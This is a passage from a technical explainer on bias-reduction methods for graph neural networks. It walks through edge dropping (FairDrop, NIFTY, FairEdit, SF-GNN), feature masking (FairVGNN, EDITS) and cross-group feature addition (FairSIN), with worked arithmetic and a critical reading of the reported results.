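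The second step comes from survey research, where it is called randomised response. A respondent facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails answers according to a second toss. The answer is then true three times in four, which corresponds to δ = 0.25. Spinelli and colleagues used that value in all their main tests.

FairDrop randomly chooses which edges to drop again in every training epoch. Over 200 epochs at δ = 0.25, a given same-group edge is used in about 50. As long as δ is below ½, almost every edge is used at some point in training, only less often than it would be without dropping. This is the best answer to the objection that edge dropping throws information away.

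For the woman in the loan example, with three female neighbours and one male, δ = 0.25 happens to be exactly right. On average 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 of the women and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 of the men remain. In general, the surviving edges are evenly mixed when

δ = ½(P_same − P_diff),

and the share of edges that survive is then 2 × P_same × P_diff. The more homophilous the graph, the higher δ must be and the fewer edges remain.

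Spinelli and colleagues describe FairDrop as a way of augmenting the training data. If the trained model makes its predictions on the complete graph, as is usual with dropout, its averages again include all of a person's same-group neighbours. Any gain in fairness must then come from how the network learned to use those neighbours.

### The arithmetic on Pokec-n

By Dai and Wang's count, Pokec-n has 697,614 same-group edges and 31,515 cross-group edges. The table gives the expected numbers in one epoch.

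| δ | Same-group edges | Cross-group edges | Share of all edges left | Same-group share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no dropping | 697,614 | 31,515 | 100% | 96% |
| 0 | 348,807 | 15,758 | 50% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 174,404 | 23,636 | 27% | 88% |
| 0.457 | 30,153 | 30,153 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 31,515 | 4% | 0% |

At the setting Spinelli and colleagues used, FairDrop removes almost three-quarters of the edges, but the vast majority of those left still connect people of the same group. The amplification factor falls only from 1.91 to 1.76. Dropping enough same-group edges to reach an even mix of same-group and cross-group edges brings the factor down to 1, but leaves only one edge in twelve.

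That still overstates what edge dropping can do here, because an even mix across the graph doesn't give each person an even mix of neighbours. Yang and colleagues count 46,134 users, out of 66,569, who have no cross-group neighbour at all. No value of δ gives them one, so any neighbours they keep are from their own region. At δ = 0.457, a user with 15 such neighbours loses all of them in about half the epochs. At δ = 0.5, all 46,134 users are isolated throughout training, and for these users, about 69% of the graph, the network has to learn from each user's own features alone, as an MLP would.

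FairDrop also deletes more edges than necessary on graphs that are already mixed, because its two survival probabilities always add up to one. About 52% of the edges in Bail are same-group, so a δ of about 0.02 gives an even mix, but FairDrop still deletes half the edges. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* has a rule that avoids this problem. The rule keeps each cross-group edge with a chosen probability p and each same-group edge with probability p × (number of cross-group edges ÷ number of same-group edges). With p = 1, it deletes about 4% of the edges in Bail. On Pokec-n, it keeps 8.6% of the edges, only slightly more than FairDrop's 8.3%, because the scarcity of cross-group edges limits any method that only deletes edges.

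### What the classifier loses

Suppose 70% of a person's neighbours share that person's label, independently of one another, and a simple classifier predicts the majority label among the neighbours. With 15 neighbours it is right 95% of the time. With 4, about as many as δ = 0.25 leaves on Pokec-n, it is right 78% of the time if ties are settled by a coin toss, and with only one it is right 70% of the time. Real neighbours aren't independent, and a real network also uses the person's own features, so the actual loss of accuracy should be smaller. But having fewer neighbours is enough to make the prediction noisier, even if same-group edges are no more informative than others.

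Same-group edges may also be more informative. In the bank where 60% of men and 40% of women repay, two men picked at random have the same label with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and so do two women. For a man and a woman, the probability is 48%. If the repayment rates were 80% and 20%, the figures would be 68% and 32%. When base rates differ between groups, replacing same-group neighbours with cross-group ones therefore tends to give people more neighbours whose labels differ from theirs.

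In Dai and Wang's early test on Pokec-n, the edges added about seven points of accuracy and nearly tripled ΔSP. Removing all the edges would presumably reverse most of both increases. Edge dropping is meant to reduce bias faster than it reduces accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues found that edges join people with the same sensitive attribute more often than people with the same label. So at least some same-group edges join people with different labels, and mixing in features from those neighbours tends to make a node's label harder to predict. Deleting these edges could leave accuracy unchanged. But FairDrop doesn't use labels, so it can't single them out, and it removes helpful and unhelpful same-group edges at the same rate. Spinelli and colleagues, who proposed FairDrop, list more selective sampling as future work because not every connection matters equally.

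### FairDrop's original results

None of the 2021 experiments measured this loss, because none involved node classification. In the first set, a network predicted missing citations between scientific papers, with a paper's topic as the "sensitive" attribute. The fairness measure was the gap between the model's rates of predicting links for same-topic and cross-topic pairs.

On the Cora citation graph, a plain GCN had an accuracy of 81.0% and a fairness gap of 53.5 points. Unbiased edge dropout gave 82.4% and 56.4 points, and FairDrop gave 82.4% and 52.9 points. Both raised accuracy equally, so that gain came from dropping edges in general. FairDrop narrowed the plain GCN's gap by 0.6 points, less than the standard deviations of about 2.5. It helped a GAT more, narrowing the gap from 54.9 to 48.9 points but lowering accuracy by one point. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the GCN's gap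 was 42.6 points with or without FairDrop.

A rival method, FairAdj, which learns a new set of edge weights, cut the gap on Cora to 32.3, but its accuracy was only 71.8. It took 41 seconds to train, compared with 2 for FairDrop. At this setting, FairDrop trains quickly but has a small effect. Spinelli and colleagues also varied δ on Citeseer. Between 0.2 and 0.3, fairness improved and AUC was at least as good as without the bias. Beyond some higher value, AUC dropped substantially, which they attributed to the drastic change in the graph and the loss of randomness.

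The second set of experiments tested more directly whether FairDrop removes sensitive information. Spinelli and colleagues combined it with Node2Vec, which learns a vector for each node from random walks through the graph, and applied it to 4,039 Facebook users with gender as the sensitive attribute. Three kinds of classifier then tried to recover gender from the vectors, and their balanced accuracy was between 49.9% and 51.3%, where chance is 50%. The same classifiers reached 53.1% to 58.9% on vectors from FairWalk, a method that makes the walks visit both groups equally often. Predictions of friendships from FairDrop's vectors were about one point less accurate than from FairWalk's. The comparison doesn't include plain Node2Vec, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by adding FairDrop.

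The removal was also less complete than those figures suggest. A neural network given the vectors of two befriended users side by side recovered their genders with 99.0% balanced accuracy. Each user has dozens of friendships in this graph, so the network may have learned to recognise individual users, but the vectors weren't safe to share either way.

### NIFTY, the critics' example

Critics who argue that edge dropping loses useful signal take their evidence from a different method, NIFTY. Agarwal and colleagues introduced NIFTY together with the German, Bail and Credit graphs, and Yang and colleagues use it on the Pokec graphs to illustrate the trade-off. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and supports it with an "edge-dropping" experiment on Pokec-n, in which accuracy fell from 68.55 to 67.24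 and ΔSP from 3.75 to 1.22. Those numbers are identical to NIFTY's in the paper's main comparison and in Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper, so both papers report the same NIFTY result and neither provides separate evidence about FairDrop.

NIFTY does drop edges, but at random, without regard to who belongs to which group. It aims at counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction stay the same when only the person's sensitive attribute changes. In each epoch it creates altered versions of the data in three ways. It adds random noise to some features, deletes some edges, and flips the sensitive attribute from 0 to 1 or back. The network then learns to give each person a similar representation in the original and the altered data, by minimising

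(1 − λ) × (classification loss) + λ × (distance between the two representations),

with λ set to 0.6. The distance depends on the angle between the vectors. NIFTY also changes the network itself. In each layer, it divides the weights that act on a node's own vector by the largest factor by which they can stretch any vector, so that a small change in the input can't grow on its way through.

Flipping only the sensitive attribute's column is a weak test of whether a model depends on that attribute, because the proxy columns and the neighbours stay the same. Wo and colleagues object that such flips rely on the assumption that the attribute does not affect the other features or the graph.

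Even so, NIFTY usually lowered ΔSP in the 2021 experiments. These are the results with a GCN:

| Graph | AUC, GCN to NIFTY | ΔSP, GCN to NIFTY | ΔEO, GCN to NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.0 to 70.3 | 41.9 to 15.1 | 31.1 to 12.6 |
| Bail | 86.5 to 81.4 | 8.5 to 3.2 | 5.9 to 3.0 |
| Credit | 73.0 to 71.9 | 10.8 to 12.4 | 8.7 to 10.1 |

With NIFTY, ΔSP fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of five backbones and three graphs. AUC fell in 12 of them, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that NIFTY doesn't sacrifice predictive performance. On Bail with a GCN, the F1 score also dropped, from 77.5 to 69.2.

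Most of that drop should not be attributed to the missing edges. Agarwal and colleagues tested the two halves of NIFTY separately on Bail. The half that includes edge dropping, which combines altered data with a similarity term, gave an AUC of 84.8 and a ΔSP of 4.3. The other half, which rescales the weights, gave an AUC of 80.0 and a ΔSP of 5.9, so rescaling lowered AUC more and improved fairness less. NIFTY's results are therefore weak evidence of how removing same-group edges affects accuracy. Measuring that effect requires running FairDrop itself on node classification, as later comparisons do.

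### Choosing the edits by gradient

Deleting edges can't help people who have no cross-group neighbours, a weakness seen in the Pokec-n count. Loveland, Pan and colleagues (2022) address this in *FairEdit* by adding cross-group edges as well as deleting same-group ones. They argue that cross-group connections may be missing because of past discrimination. Where lenders and insurers kept racial groups in separate neighbourhoods, the network lacks edges that would exist had people been treated more fairly.

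After each training step, the brute-force version of Loveland and colleagues' method tries adding or removing every possible edge, one at a time. It measures how many predictions would change if people's sensitive attributes were flipped, and keeps the edit with the best score. The Credit dataset has 30,000 people, so each round would test about 900 million edits, and Loveland and colleagues did not run this version on it.

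FairEdit replaces the search with an estimate:

1. Propose a random set of edits, some adding cross-group edges and some removing same-group edges.
2. Run the network on the original and the edited graph, and add up the absolute differences between the two sets of predictions.
3. Compute the gradient of that total with respect to each proposed edge, which estimates how strongly the edge affects the predictions.
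4. Make the one edit with the largest gradient, and continue training.

The reasoning behind the third step is incomplete. An edge with a large gradient strongly affects the predictions, but the method ignores the gradient's sign, and the total doesn't contain the sensitive attribute. A strong effect could therefore narrow or widen the difference between the groups.

The results are correspondingly mixed. With a GCN:

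| Graph | F1, GCN to FairEdit | ΔSP, GCN to FairEdit | ΔEO, GCN to FairEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.6 to 69.2 | 40.6 to 44.8 | 37.9 to 46.3 |
| Bail | 77.3 to 81.3 | 9.9 to 7.8 | 4.6 to 1.4 |
| Credit | 79.3 to 79.7 | 13.7 to 12.2 | 13.6 to 12.5 |

FairEdit succeeded on the Bail graph, but it's hard to credit its edits with all of the improvement. Loveland and colleagues limited the brute-force version to ten edits and found that this was generally enough. If FairEdit made a similar number, it changed about ten of the graph's 321,308 edges, yet F1 rose by four points. The researchers report no standard deviations, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for part of the rise. With GraphSAGE on the same graph, F1 also rose, from 77.8 to 82.3, while ΔSP increased from 0.2 to 1.5.

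Loveland and colleagues also reran FairGNN and NIFTY and could not reproduce the published figures, even with the published settings. They measured a ΔSP of 44.8 for NIFTY with a GCN on the German dataset, while Agarwal and colleagues had reported 15.1. That gap is far larger than most of the differences between methods in this section.

Yang and colleagues argue that adding edges can be impractical, because a method that looks for good additions may have to compare every pair of unconnected people, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. In their tests, EDITS, which edits features as well as edges, ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs. They accept that deleting edges is more practical, but object to what it discards.

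### Targeting hubs and triangles

If deleting same-group edges wholesale removes too much signal, a designer can try to delete only the most harmful ones. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, from August 2026, presents a method of this kind, SF-GNN. It marks a same-group edge as bias-prone if at least one of two further conditions holds:

- one of the two people is a hub, with more neighbours than a set proportion of the graph;
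- the two people have a neighbour in common, so that the edge is part of a triangle.

The reasoning is that a same-group edge has more chances to spread the sensitive attribute over several layers if it touches a hub, whose vector enters many averages, or belongs to a triangle, where information can return to the node where it started. In each layer, SF-GNN deletes each bias-prone edge with probability p and otherwise multiplies its message by a factor γ below 1. All other edges keep their full weight.

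The training loss also includes a penalty on the gap between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, similar to FairGNN's covariance penalty. The weight on this gap penalty rises from zero over the first 100 epochs.

The filter is milder and less selective than its description suggests. In the tests, the threshold for a hub was the 40th, 50th or 60th percentile. At the 50th, half of all people are hubs, and since hubs have the most edges, most same-group edges must qualify. The tested values of p ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and those of γ from 0.7 to 0.9, so a bias-prone edge keeps 49% to 81% of its weight on average. Even if every same-group edge in Pokec-n qualified, the strongest setting would only reduce same-group neighbours' share of the total weight from 96% to 92%.

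SF-GNN had higher accuracy and lower ΔSP than a plain GCN on three datasets. On Credit, accuracy rose from 66.0 to 72.5 and ΔSP fell from 3.5 to 1.5. On Income, a graph of 14,821 people from US census data with race as the sensitive attribute, accuracy rose from 63.8 to 74.6 and ΔSP fell from 14.7 to 3.4. On Pokec-n, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.3 and ΔSP fell from 1.6 to 1.1, although ΔEO rose slightly. These gains may not all come from the filter, because SF-GNN also has extra connections between layers, normalisation and a larger final classifier, which the plain GCN may lack. Switching off one component of SF-GNN at a time tests the filter more fairly. The table gives ΔSP for each version.

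| Graph | Full SF-GNN | No filter | Same number of edges filtered at random | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.3 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| German | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Credit | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Income | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 21.8 |
| Pokec-n | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

On Credit and Income, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ΔSP, and ΔSP is slightly lower without the filter. Filtering random edges works about as well as filtering the chosen ones on every graph except NBA. Marking every same-group edge, without regard to hubs or triangles, gave a lower ΔSP than the full rule on German, Credit and Income. The paper attributes the gains to targeted filtering, but only the NBA results clearly support that. The NBA test set has about 100 players, roughly 27 of them from overseas, so changing the prediction for one overseas player moves that group's rate of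 positive predictions by almost four percentage points.

Edge dropping did better on accuracy in the same experiment. On NBA, the full method was as accurate as the version without the filter, and on the other four graphs it was 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate. A filter this light doesn't seem to reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it also leaves most of the same-group signal in place.

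## Masking features that reveal the sensitive attribute

Feature masking keeps every edge and hides columns of the feature table instead. The simplest version computes each column's correlation with the sensitive attribute,

ρ = Cov(x, s) / (σ_x · σ_s),

ranks the columns by the size of ρ, and sets the top few to zero for everyone. A bank that wants its model to ignore gender might drop the gender column and years in the current job, and keep income if men and women earn about the same. The calculation is cheap, and anyone can inspect the list of hidden columns. The trouble is that message passing can change the correlations before the network classifies anyone.

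### How averaging changes a correlation

Suppose the two groups are equally large, with s = +1 in one and −1 in the other, and a column equals 0.2s plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Its correlation with s is 0.2/√(0.04 + 1), or about 0.20. Averaging the column over 25 neighbours from the same group leaves the 0.2s unchanged, because all 25 share the same s, but reduces the variance of the noise to 1/25 = 0.04. The correlation rises to 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.71. Guessing each person's group from the sign of the value would be right 58% of the time before averaging and 84% after.

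Cross-group neighbours weaken the effect. If 20 of the 25 neighbours are from the node's own group, the correlation after averaging is about 0.51, and with an even mix it is zero.

Averaging changes the order of the columns because neighbours resemble each other more in some columns than in others. If every column behaved like this one, the order would stay the same and the ranking would still find the right ones. Take a second column equal to 0.5s plus noise, and suppose that all 25 neighbours have the same noise value as the person in the middle. Its correlation with s is then 0.45 both before and after averaging. The second column has the higher correlation in the raw table, 0.45 against 0.20, but the first has the higher correlation after averaging, 0.71 against 0.45, so a bank that used the raw table to choose one column to hide would choose the wrong one.

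A column can start with no relation to the sensitive attribute, like the seventh column in the German dataset, and become related to it through message passing. In *EDITS*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a synthetic network of 1,000 people with two columns that had the same distribution for men and women. They linked the men with the highest values mainly to each other, and did the same for the women with the lowest values. After message passing, the men's and women's distributions differed because the bias was in the choice of edges.

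### The masking test

Wang and colleagues tested both rankings by hiding four columns at a time, chosen either by their correlation in the raw table or by their correlation after propagation. The raw ranking always includes the sensitive column, which correlates perfectly with itself. These are the results on German:

| Network | Measure | No mask | Four columns by raw correlation | Four columns by correlation after propagation |
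|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | AUC | 74.11 | 73.78 | 72.75 |
| GCN | ΔSP | 35.17 | 11.39 | 8.29 |
| GIN | AUC | 72.71 | 71.66 | 70.77 |
| GIN | ΔSP | 13.56 | 3.01 | 1.46 |
| MLP | AUC | 71.98 | 69.89 | 70.54 |
| MLP | ΔSP | 29.26 | 8.25 | 6.58 |

With a GCN, the raw ranking cut ΔSP by two-thirds and lowered AUC by 0.33 points. Switching to the other ranking lowered ΔSP by another 3.1 points and AUC by about one more point.

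Wang and colleagues explain the second step by the change in the ranking after propagation. The MLP results make this explanation less certain, because the MLP's ΔSP was also lower with the second ranking, even though propagation can't leak anything into an MLP. The German dataset has only 1,000 clients, and the plain GCN's ΔSP varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.3 in the main experiments, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

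On Credit, masking had little effect. With a GCN, ΔSP fell from 12.86 to 12.00 and AUC from 73.86 to 72.92. The two rankings gave identical results because propagation had hardly changed the correlations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to homophily, which is higher in Credit than in German. Homophily can't be the whole reason, because in the calculation above all the neighbours were from the same group and the correlation still more than tripled. For averaging to leave the correlations almost unchanged, neighbours must also have similar feature values.

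Credit's edges probably add little to its features. They link people with similar rows, and Qian and colleagues point out that such edges largely repeat what the features already contain. German's edges are built the same way, but the average client in German is linked to about 4.5% of the other clients, while the average person in Credit is linked to only 0.3% of the others. Neighbours in Credit are therefore likely to be closer matches, and averaging the features of near-identical people cancels little noise.

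This explains why the two rankings agreed, but not why hiding four columns barely reduced ΔSP. The MLP uses no edges, and its ΔSP on Credit still fell only from 11.85 to 11.50, so the nine remaining columns must be enough to produce nearly the whole gap. Hiding a few columns works when the information about the group is concentrated in them, but in Credit that information seems to be spread across the columns.

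### How FairVGNN learns a mask

Wang and colleagues' own method, FairVGNN, learns which columns to hide while it trains the classifier. In outline, each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw ten random masks. Each mask has a 1 or a 0 for every column, and column j gets a 1 with a learned probability p_j.
2. Multiply the feature table by each mask, which gives ten "views" of the data with different columns set to zero for everyone.
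3. Run the GNN on each view, and train a classifier to predict the label and a discriminator to guess the sensitive attribute from the representations.
4. Adjust the probabilities p_j so that the discriminator's guesses move towards 0.5.
5. Limit the GNN's weights on the columns that the masks often hide.

The discriminator works on representations, which already include the effect of message passing. The fourth step therefore responds to what a feature column reveals about the sensitive attribute after propagation, with any backbone and without computing a correlation.

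A random 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in p_j usually leaves the mask as it was. FairVGNN gets around this with a standard device called Gumbel-Softmax. Each column has two learned scores, π₁ for keeping it and π₂ for hiding it. The method adds random noise, g₁ and g₂, to their logarithms and computes

exp((log π₁ + g₁)/τ) / [exp((log π₁ + g₁)/τ) + exp((log π₂ + g₂)/τ)].

When τ is small, the result is nearly always close to 0 or 1, like a binary mask, but it varies smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust them.

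The classifier and the discriminator each train on the usual cross-entropy. The mask has its own loss,

average of (d(h) − 0.5)² + α × (number of hidden columns),

where d(h) is the discriminator's probability that s = 1. Wang and colleagues prove that if α is 0 and the discriminator is the best possible, the minimum of this loss gives a ΔSP of zero. Hiding every column also reaches that minimum, which is why the second term is there.

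The second term is odd as printed. The first term can never exceed 0.25, and Wang and colleagues tried α values of 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 or 1, hiding even one column would raise the second term by more than it could lower the first, so the exact minimum would hide nothing. Dividing the penalty by the number of columns would solve this, and stopping training early might too. The loss also contains no label, so it penalizes hiding a column that is vital for predicting repayment no more than hiding a useless one.

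### Clamping the weights

FairVGNN's fifth step is a safeguard in case the views still reveal the sensitive attribute. It clips every first-layer weight on column j to between −ε·p_j and ε·p_j, where p_j is now the share of the ten masks that keep the column. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.09 for a column kept by nine masks and 0.02 for one kept by two.

The theoretical case for clamping is a bound on the distance between the two groups' average representations. For one layer that averages each person with their neighbours, it simplifies to

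distance ≤ (2χ − 1) · ε · √n · Σ p_j |Δ_j|,

where χ is again the share of same-group people in the average, n is the number of values in a representation, and Δ_j is the difference between the groups' averages in column j. Take χ = 0.8, ε = 0.1, the n = 16 that Wang and colleagues used, and a single column in which the groups differ by 1. The bound is 0.22 if p_j is 0.9 and 0.05 if p_j is 0.2.

The bound doesn't apply to predictions, because the classifier's weights have no limit. Making ε ten times smaller shrinks the bound tenfold, but the weights can grow tenfold to compensate. The classifier can't as easily undo differences between the columns' limits. The bound also covers only the groups' average representations, so the groups' representations could still differ in spread.

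### What FairVGNN achieved

| Graph | Accuracy, GCN to FairVGNN | AUC, GCN to FairVGNN | ΔSP, GCN to FairVGNN | ΔEO, GCN to FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 73.4 to 70.2 | 74.1 to 72.4 | 35.2 to 1.7 | 25.2 to 0.9 |
| Credit | 73.7 to 78.0 | 73.9 to 71.3 | 12.9 to 5.0 | 10.6 to 3.6 |
| Bail | 84.6 to 84.7 | 87.1 to 85.7 | 7.4 to 6.5 | 5.0 to 5.0 |

Across all measures and graphs, FairVGNN ranked better on average than FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS with each of three backbones. On the German graph, it nearly eliminated both fairness gaps while accuracy fell by about three points. Accuracy rose on the Credit graph.

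The small gaps in those two results are little evidence that the masks removed anything, because FairVGNN seems to have given nearly everyone the same prediction. About 70% of the German clients are good credit risks, so a model that approved everybody would have an accuracy of 70%, an F1 score of 82.4 and a ΔSP of zero. With a GIN backbone, FairVGNN had an accuracy of 70.2, an F1 score of 82.4 and a ΔSP of 0.4. With a GCN, its accuracy and F1 score imply that it approved about 97% of the clients, against about 81% for the plain GCN. In Credit, about 78% of people did not default. The same arithmetic suggests that the share of people predicted to pay rose from about 68% to about 92%, which would explain how accuracy could go up while AUC went down.

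On Bail, accuracy and F1 barely changed, and ΔSP fell by 0.8 points, about one standard deviation. GraphSAGE improved more on Bail, with accuracy rising from 86.7 to 88.4 and ΔSP falling from 2.2 to 1.1, although ΔEO rose from 0.8 to 1.7.

Wang and colleagues also removed the masks and the clamping in turn. The table gives ΔSP with a GCN.

| Graph | Plain GCN | Neither | Clamping only | Masks only | Full FairVGNN |
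|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit | 12.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Bail | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The German figure for the full method differs from the 1.7 in the main results. On German, ΔSP fell by 27 points even without either part, probably because the discriminator can still train the GNN directly. On Credit, the two parts account for most of the improvement, and clamping with the same limit for every column did more than the masks. Clamping also made some results worse. With a GIN on Bail, the full method was two points less accurate than the version without clamping, and its ΔSP was slightly higher.

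### EDITS: changing the data before training

EDITS changes both features and edges before any network trains on them, so any backbone can use the edited data without retuning a fairness method for each one.

EDITS measures bias by the Wasserstein-1 distance instead of correlation. This distance is the smallest average change that would make one group's values match the other's. If three men have spent 6, 8 and 10 years in their jobs and three women have spent 2, 4 and 6, the distance is 4 years. The distance also detects differences that correlation misses. If two men have values of 5 and 5 and two women have values of 3 and 7, the averages are equal and the correlation with gender is zero, but the distance is 2.

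Dong and colleagues define attribute bias as the average of this distance over all columns of the table. Structural bias is the same average after propagation, computed on

(β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H) × (feature table),

where P mixes each person's row with the neighbours' rows, P² does so twice, and the weights β usually shrink with distance. EDITS lowers both kinds of bias at once, so it takes account of columns that become revealing only after propagation.

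Computing the distance exactly is intractable here, so EDITS estimates it. For each column, a small network looks for a function, not too steep, whose average differs as much as possible between the groups. The method then alternates between updating these networks and making two kinds of edit:

- It multiplies each column by a learned weight between 0 and 1 to reduce the distance, with a penalty for straying from the original table, and sets the smallest weights to zero.
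- It treats every possible edge as an adjustable number, reduces the distance in the same way, and finally adds or deletes the edges whose numbers have changed most.

These are Dong and colleagues' results with a GCN, using the small versions of the Pokec graphs:

| Graph | Change in attribute bias | AUC, GCN to EDITS | ΔSP, GCN to EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −62% | 74.5 to 71.0 | 43.1 to 2.0 |
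| Credit | −77% | 73.6 to 70.2 | 12.9 to 9.1 |
| Bail | −59% | 86.9 to 86.0 | 7.9 to 5.4 |
| Pokec-z | −23% | 67.8 to 67.4 | 5.7 to 2.7 |
| Pokec-n | −22% | 63.2 to 61.8 | 3.4 to 0.9 |

ΔSP fell on all five graphs, and AUC fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues found smaller improvements when they ran EDITS themselves, with a ΔSP of 10.9 on Credit and 6.6 on Bail.

Credit had the largest drop in attribute bias but the smallest proportional drop in ΔSP. The column weights may be part of the reason. Multiplying a column by 0.1 makes the distance between the groups ten times smaller, but the column still contains the same information, and a network can undo the scaling with a weight ten times larger. EDITS removes a column's information only when it sets the column to zero.

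Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty that keeps the features close to the original. On the German dataset, relaxing it at first lowered ΔSP from 35.3 to 4.6, while F1 fell from 81.7 to 80.0. Relaxing it much further lowered ΔSP only to 2.9, while F1 fell to 76.2, more than twice the earlier drop.

EDITS is limited to fairly small graphs because its edge step needs a number for every pair of people. That means about 59 million numbers for the small Pokec-z and 4.4 billion for the full Pokec-n. A single copy of the Pokec-n numbers takes about 18 gigabytes, and training needs several copies. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran EDITS on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It ran out of memory on two graphs of scientific co-authors and on both full Pokec graphs, as it did on the Pokec graphs for Yang and colleagues. FairVGNN ran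 on the Pokec graphs but not on the co-author graphs, probably because their feature tables have 5,694 columns and FairVGNN makes ten masked copies of the table.

### When one column holds both signals

Multiplying a column by a mask value cannot remove the sensitive attribute and keep the label information when the column contains both. Suppose a column equals y + s plus some noise, where y is the label and s is the sensitive attribute. Years in the current job could be like this, if long tenure predicts repayment and men also tend to have longer tenure. A mask value m scales y, s and the noise equally, so any m above zero keeps them in the same proportion, and m = 0 removes them all.

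Masking can also remove the feature needed to separate the label signal from the sensitive one. If a second column equals s, subtracting it from the first column leaves y plus noise, which predicts the label and reveals nothing about the group. But the second column correlates perfectly with the sensitive attribute, so masking by a ranking of correlations removes it first, and the network can then use only the first column, which contains both signals.

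Wo and colleagues criticize masking because of this kind of entanglement. In their "feature-masking" test on Pokec-n, accuracy fell from 68.55 to 66.10. These figures are the same as in their FairVGNN results, so the drop reflects the discriminator and the clamping as well as the masks.

The entanglement matters less in datasets where the most revealing columns do little to predict the label. Masking those columns barely reduces accuracy, as with the first four columns on German. Song and Palanisamy's MAPPING accounts for this directly by keeping moderately revealing columns that help predict the label, which FairVGNN's loss cannot do.

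Two later methods make the mask more flexible. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) describes a separate, trainable mask for each person. If men average 8 years in their jobs and women 4, such a mask could halve the men's values, which would make the averages equal and keep the order within each group. A mask that applies the same multiplier to everyone can't do that. The drawback is that the method has to know or infer each person's group, because the right multiplier depends on it.

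*Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025) proposes ADPrompt, which scales down revealing features at the input and then adds correcting vectors during message passing, where new leakage can arise. The paper includes a proof that the scaled features hold no more information about the sensitive attribute than the originals. This is true of any processing that depends only on the features, and it is equally true of information about the label.

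## The case for adding information instead of removing it

Masking a column that mixes creditworthiness with gender removes useful information, while keeping it leaves the sensitive information in. Yang and colleagues argue that filtering in general has this weakness, because the edges and features that carry sensitive information also carry unrelated information. They propose keeping all the edges and features and adding new features that counteract the sensitive information until it cancels out.

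In the loan example, the woman's neighbours are three women with 3, 4 and 5 years in their jobs and a man with 8, an average of 5. Deleting the women with 3 and 5 years leaves an even mix of women and men with an average of 6. Counting the man three times also gives an even mix and an average of 6, since (3 + 4 + 5 + 3 × 8)/6 = 6, but it keeps all four rows.

The second average is also less noisy. If each neighbour's value contains independent noise of the same size, an average with weights w is as noisy as a plain average of (Σw)²/Σw² people. This is 4 people for the original average, 3 after reweighting and 2 after deletion, so reweighting avoids half of the loss from deletion. It avoids a smaller share where cross-group neighbours are rare. With fifteen women and one man, the numbers are 16, 3.75 and 2.

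Wo and colleagues make the same criticism of filtering, and so do Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement*. Zhu, Li and colleagues propose FairSAD, which tries to separate sensitive information from the rest instead of cancelling it. FairSAD splits each representation into several channels. For every edge, a small network uses the two people's features to divide the edge's weight among the channels, according to which hidden factor probably explains the link. Each channel then passes its own messages. Training penalises dependence between channels, so that information about gender should collect in one of them. FairSAD still uses a learned mask, but only after this attempted separation, to weaken that channel's relation to gender.

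### FairSIN's three versions

FairSIN adds features from cross-group neighbours. The parameter δ sets how much it adds, and Yang and colleagues tuned δ between 0 and 10.

The simplest version, FairSIN-G, changes only the edge weights. A same-group edge keeps a weight of 1 and a cross-group edge gets 1 + δ, so counting the man three times corresponds to δ = 2. Reweighting can't do much on Pokec-n, where same-group edges outnumber cross-group edges by 22 to 1. Giving the two kinds of edge equal total weight would need a δ of about 21. At δ = 10, cross-group edges have only a third of the total weight, and nothing changes for the 46,134 users who have no cross-group neighbour.

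FairSIN-F reaches those users by estimating the neighbours they lack:

1. For each person with at least one cross-group neighbour, average the feature rows of those neighbours.
2. Train an MLP to predict that average from the person's own row, by minimising the squared error.
3. Replace every person's row x with x + δ × MLP(x), and train any GNN on the new table.

On Pokec-n, the MLP learns from the other 20,435 users, who have about 2.4 cross-group neighbours each, so the averages it trains on are noisy. Its output for each user depends only on that user's own row, so the added features may not carry any new information.

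The full model, called simply FairSIN, repeats the addition in every layer. It adds δ × MLP(h) to each representation h before passing messages, with a separate MLP and a separate δ for each layer. It also has a discriminator that guesses the sensitive attribute from the final representations. Training alternates between three updates:

- The MLPs minimise their prediction error minus the discriminator's loss.
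- The GNN minimises the classification loss minus the discriminator's loss.
- The discriminator minimises its own loss.

The MLPs in the full model estimate cross-group neighbours and, because of the first update, also learn to add whatever makes the discriminator fail.

### The gap that remains

The amplification rule's assumptions give the effect of adding cross-group features. Take a linear score with an average of m_A in group A and m_B in group B, and a gap g = m_A − m_B. If cross-group neighbours are typical members of their group, the expected scores after the addition are

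- m_A + δ · m_B for a node in group A,
- m_B + δ · m_A for a node in group B.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(1 − δ) · g.

In the bank, where men average 8 years in their jobs and women 4, the numbers are:

| δ | Men's average | Women's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
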